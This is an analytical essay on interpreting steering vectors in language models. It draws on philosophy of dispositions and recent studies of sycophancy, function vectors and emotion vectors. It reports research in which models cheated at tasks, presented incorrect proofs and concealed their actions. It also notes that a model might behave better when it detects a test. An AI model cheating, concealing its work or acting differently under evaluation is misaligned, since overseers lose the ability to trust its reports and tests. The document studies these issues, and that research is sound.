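A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition and describe it by a stimulus (being struck) and a manifestation (breaking). The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a conditional: an object is disposed to do $M$ in condition $C$ if and only if it would do $M$ if $C$ were the case. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle endorsed this analysis.

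A steering vector could give a model a disposition in this sense. A model steered with a sycophancy vector may answer a question about the capital of France as usual, then agree when the user asserts something false.

Many dispositions have more than one stimulus and manifestation. Ryle called these multi-track dispositions, and Dennett explains the term in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* using a bank account. An account's balance is only a large system of if-thens. The bank will honor payments up to a certain amount, charge for the state of the account at a certain rate, and let its machines pay out so much money. Dennett imagines a man who learns that his account is overdrawn and mistakenly concludes that the bank is storing "anti-cash" in a container with his name on it, though opening the vault would not reveal the overdraft.

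Looking for "flattery" in the token readout of a sycophancy vector may be a similar mistake. Flattery can show itself as praise for a bad poem, agreement about a tax rule or silence about an error, and these have no words in common. (Most metaphysicians accept multi-track dispositions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites E. J. Lowe as denying that there are any.)

In a way, even the J-lens shows dispositions. Gurnee and colleagues describe its output as the words that an activation is, on average, disposed to make the model say. But each of these dispositions is to produce only one particular token, and the averaging can hide a disposition whose effects vary with context.

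Strictly speaking, the disposition belongs to the model and not to the vector. In David Lewis's refinement of the simple analysis, a glass is fragile because it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to make it break. In a steered model, that property would be the added vector together with the weights. Glass and china are both fragile despite their different structures, so on this view it is unsurprising that hundreds of perpendicular vectors can produce the same behavior.

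Smith's essay supports this answer with a different argument. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that models represent many features as directions but doubts that this is true of all or nearly all features. Smith argues that some knowledge is tacit, a distinction taken from Dennett. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing a statement of the rule. AlphaZero can choose one move over another because of a long search, and the reasons for that choice may not be stored in any single place in the system. The decision probably is stored in one place, and Smith mentions the refusal direction as a variable of this kind, which would reveal that the model is going to refuse but not why.

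The analysis of dispositions also has well-known counterexamples, and each has a counterpart in steering experiments.

- **Maskers.** A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, although it is still fragile. A system prompt that demands one-word answers could hide a disposition to praise in the same way.
- **Mimickers.** A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates the noise tore it apart. A strong vector could damage a model until it merely repeated the user's claims, which would look like agreement.
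- **Finks.** A device could make a dead electrical wire live whenever something touches it, or make a live wire dead. A model that detects a test and behaves better for its duration resembles the wire that goes dead.

Lewis's reply to the mimicker case is that the dish doesn't break by the standard process for fragile things. Researchers can apply this reply to a steered model by checking whether the vector produces agreement through the same components that produce ordinary agreement.

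Another analysis, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, replaces the single conditional with a proportion, so that a glass is fragile if it would break in enough of the cases in which something strikes it. This lets fragility come in degrees, and it resembles how researchers measure steering, as a rate over many prompts. But nobody has a principled way to weight the possible cases, and a sycophancy score has the same weakness because it depends on which prompts someone chose to include.

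The main problem with calling a direction a disposition is that any vector that changes behavior gives the model some disposition, even a random vector that makes it produce nonsense. "Concept" would then mean a causal role, a pattern of links between inputs and outputs, and the answer becomes informative only once someone specifies the pattern. Ryle thought that this could be done without studying mechanisms. Dennett replies that Ryle might have been right if brains were no more complicated than banks. A bank has to state its rules for what it will do in each case, so customers can rely on them without knowing how its computers work. Nobody has written down such rules for a language model, and without some idea of the mechanism, results on 200 prompts are a poor guide to its behavior on an unusual new prompt.

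### Several concepts at once

A contrastive vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If flattering answers are also longer, warmer and more likely to begin with "Yes", the vector will include those differences too. The "sycophancy" vectors that mix agreement with praise may be combinations of this kind.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give an example of such mixing in function vectors. They tested four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts.

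They then looked for attention heads that respond to the relation regardless of format. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts to check whether prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. Of the 20 heads that ranked highest on this similarity measure, at most four were also among the 20 with the largest effect on the answers.

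To compare the two kinds of vector, they mixed antonym examples and French translations in one prompt that ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, from adding each antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
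|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French examples combines "antonym" with "French". The vector from multiple-choice examples mostly promotes the answer format, and someone who saw only the bracket would not guess that it came from antonyms.

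Contrastive vectors should have less of this problem because the subtraction removes most of a shared format, whereas Opiełka and colleagues summed head outputs without subtracting anything. If a behavioral vector combines several components, vectors from differently designed contrasts should overlap only partly, and the components should have separate effects.

A behavioral direction could be a bundle of several concepts, and even a small bundle can look like noise if each concept is only moderately readable. Apart from rescaling, a vector's token scores are the sum of its parts' scores, so a bundle of readable concepts should give a mixture of readable words, but each part's contribution is weaker than its score alone. For example, the last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with its best token. As one of three equally long, perpendicular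 parts, it would contribute only $0.12/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.07, which is roughly what a random direction reaches with its best token. On this account, "concept" can still mean a category, but it is a mistake to expect only one per direction.

### Emotions or situations

A vector can also be misnamed when two things nearly always occur together. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises this possibility for the emotion vectors that Anthropic used in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The "desperation" vector became more active while the model kept failing at a task, then less active when the model found a way to cheat. Anthropic took this as a sign that negative emotions may drive some bad behavior.

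Peiris suggests that the model may instead represent its situation as an agent running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from stories about desperate characters would partly capture the situation, whether or not the model has anything like an emotion. Almost any direction that correlates with the stories' labels could be mistaken for an emotion vector.

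Three observations seem to support the idea that behavioral directions represent situations. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable, and the activation of its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof. In another set of experiments, vectors for an emotion (paranoia) and a character trait (perfectionism) both made the model more careful. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding "desperation" and subtracting "calm" both increased cheating, but the model used plenty of desperate language when "calm" was subtracted and none when "desperation" was added.

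None of this is decisive. People are often satisfied with wrong proofs, and a desperate person can cheat calmly. Peiris complains that one can always find some emotion to explain a result, but the same objection applies to explaining it by a situation.

Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. For those episodes, Anthropic reported SAE features such as "strategic manipulation" but no emotion vector results. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss something important, but the "desperation" vector could still be correctly named. Testing the name would require separating the emotion from the situation, for example with one story about a stranded climber who calmly accepts that no rescue is coming and another about a student who panics over a lost pen. If the vector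 responded more to the climber, "desperation" would be the wrong word.

A sycophancy vector has the same problem when all its examples involve a user with a false belief. It might track the fact that the user is wrong as much as the model's willingness to agree.

### A handle on the output

Some steering vectors may push the model into a behavior through a mechanism that it never uses on its own. Nadaf cites a study by Makelov and colleagues in which steering could work through "dormant pathways", disconnected from where the model seemed to encode the information. The approval-seeking directions of Jain and colleagues are another candidate, because adding them caused sycophancy but removing them had little effect. The best argument is that more than 800 perpendicular vectors made a small Qwen model write code, and the model seems unlikely to have 800 separate concepts for doing so.

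Zou and colleagues list four kinds of evidence about a direction, which help to state what this answer predicts:

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Expected result for a handle |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Check whether activity along the direction predicts the behavior | It doesn't |
| Manipulation | Add or subtract the direction | The behavior changes |
| Termination | Remove the direction from ordinary runs | The behavior continues |
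| Recovery | Remove the behavior's whole representation, then restore only the direction | The behavior may return |

Most steering papers report the manipulation test, which is the only one a handle is sure to pass. A handle might pass the recovery test too, because restoring a direction also pushes the model. A direction that fails the termination test may still be one the model normally uses, because the model may have a backup for it.

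The strongest reply to the view that the vector is only a handle for changing behavior, and not a concept, is that a handle must still act on something in the model. If adding a vector at layer 8 leads to the state in which the model ordinarily flatters at layer 16, there may be a concept at layer 16 that the vector reaches in an unusual way. The view would then be true of the vector at layer 8 but might not hold at later layers. It also depends on what "concept" means. Every handle has a causal role while someone is adding it, so anyone who denies that it is a concept has to require that a concept also play a role in unsteered runs.

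### Telling the answers apart

All five answers can explain why the refusal vector in Llama 3.2 3B reads as "istan", "nowhere" and "sympath". The lens may be wrong for layer 12. An instruction to refuse, like a loop counter, may have no words of its own. A disposition may promote different words for different requests. A bundle may dilute the words associated with each part, and a handle may have no associated words at all. A comment on Smith's essay makes a related point about features in general: existing techniques can't distinguish a model without a suitable direction from one whose directions people can't interpret.

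Behavior and interventions can do more. For a sycophancy vector, these results would favor one answer over another:

| Test | Result | Answer it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector while the model judges whether a stranger's letter is flattering | Its judgments change | An ordinary concept |
| The same test | Only its own answers become more flattering | An instruction or a disposition |
| Trace the vector and a written instruction to flatter | The same later components carry both effects | An instruction |
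| Compute vectors from essays, multiple choice and several languages | They share a part, and the remainders have effects of their own | A bundle |
| Remove the direction at all layers and positions while the model flatters without steering | It flatters as much as before | A handle |

An instruction and a disposition are hard to separate because following an instruction can create a disposition. A person told to be polite all evening has a disposition to be polite for that evening. If the vector and the written instruction worked through different components, "disposition" would be the safer term because it doesn't imply a particular mechanism.

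The best first test would be to compare vectors from different sources, because a vector that combines a concept, an instruction and leftover formatting would give mixed results on every other test, and nobody could tell which part was responsible.
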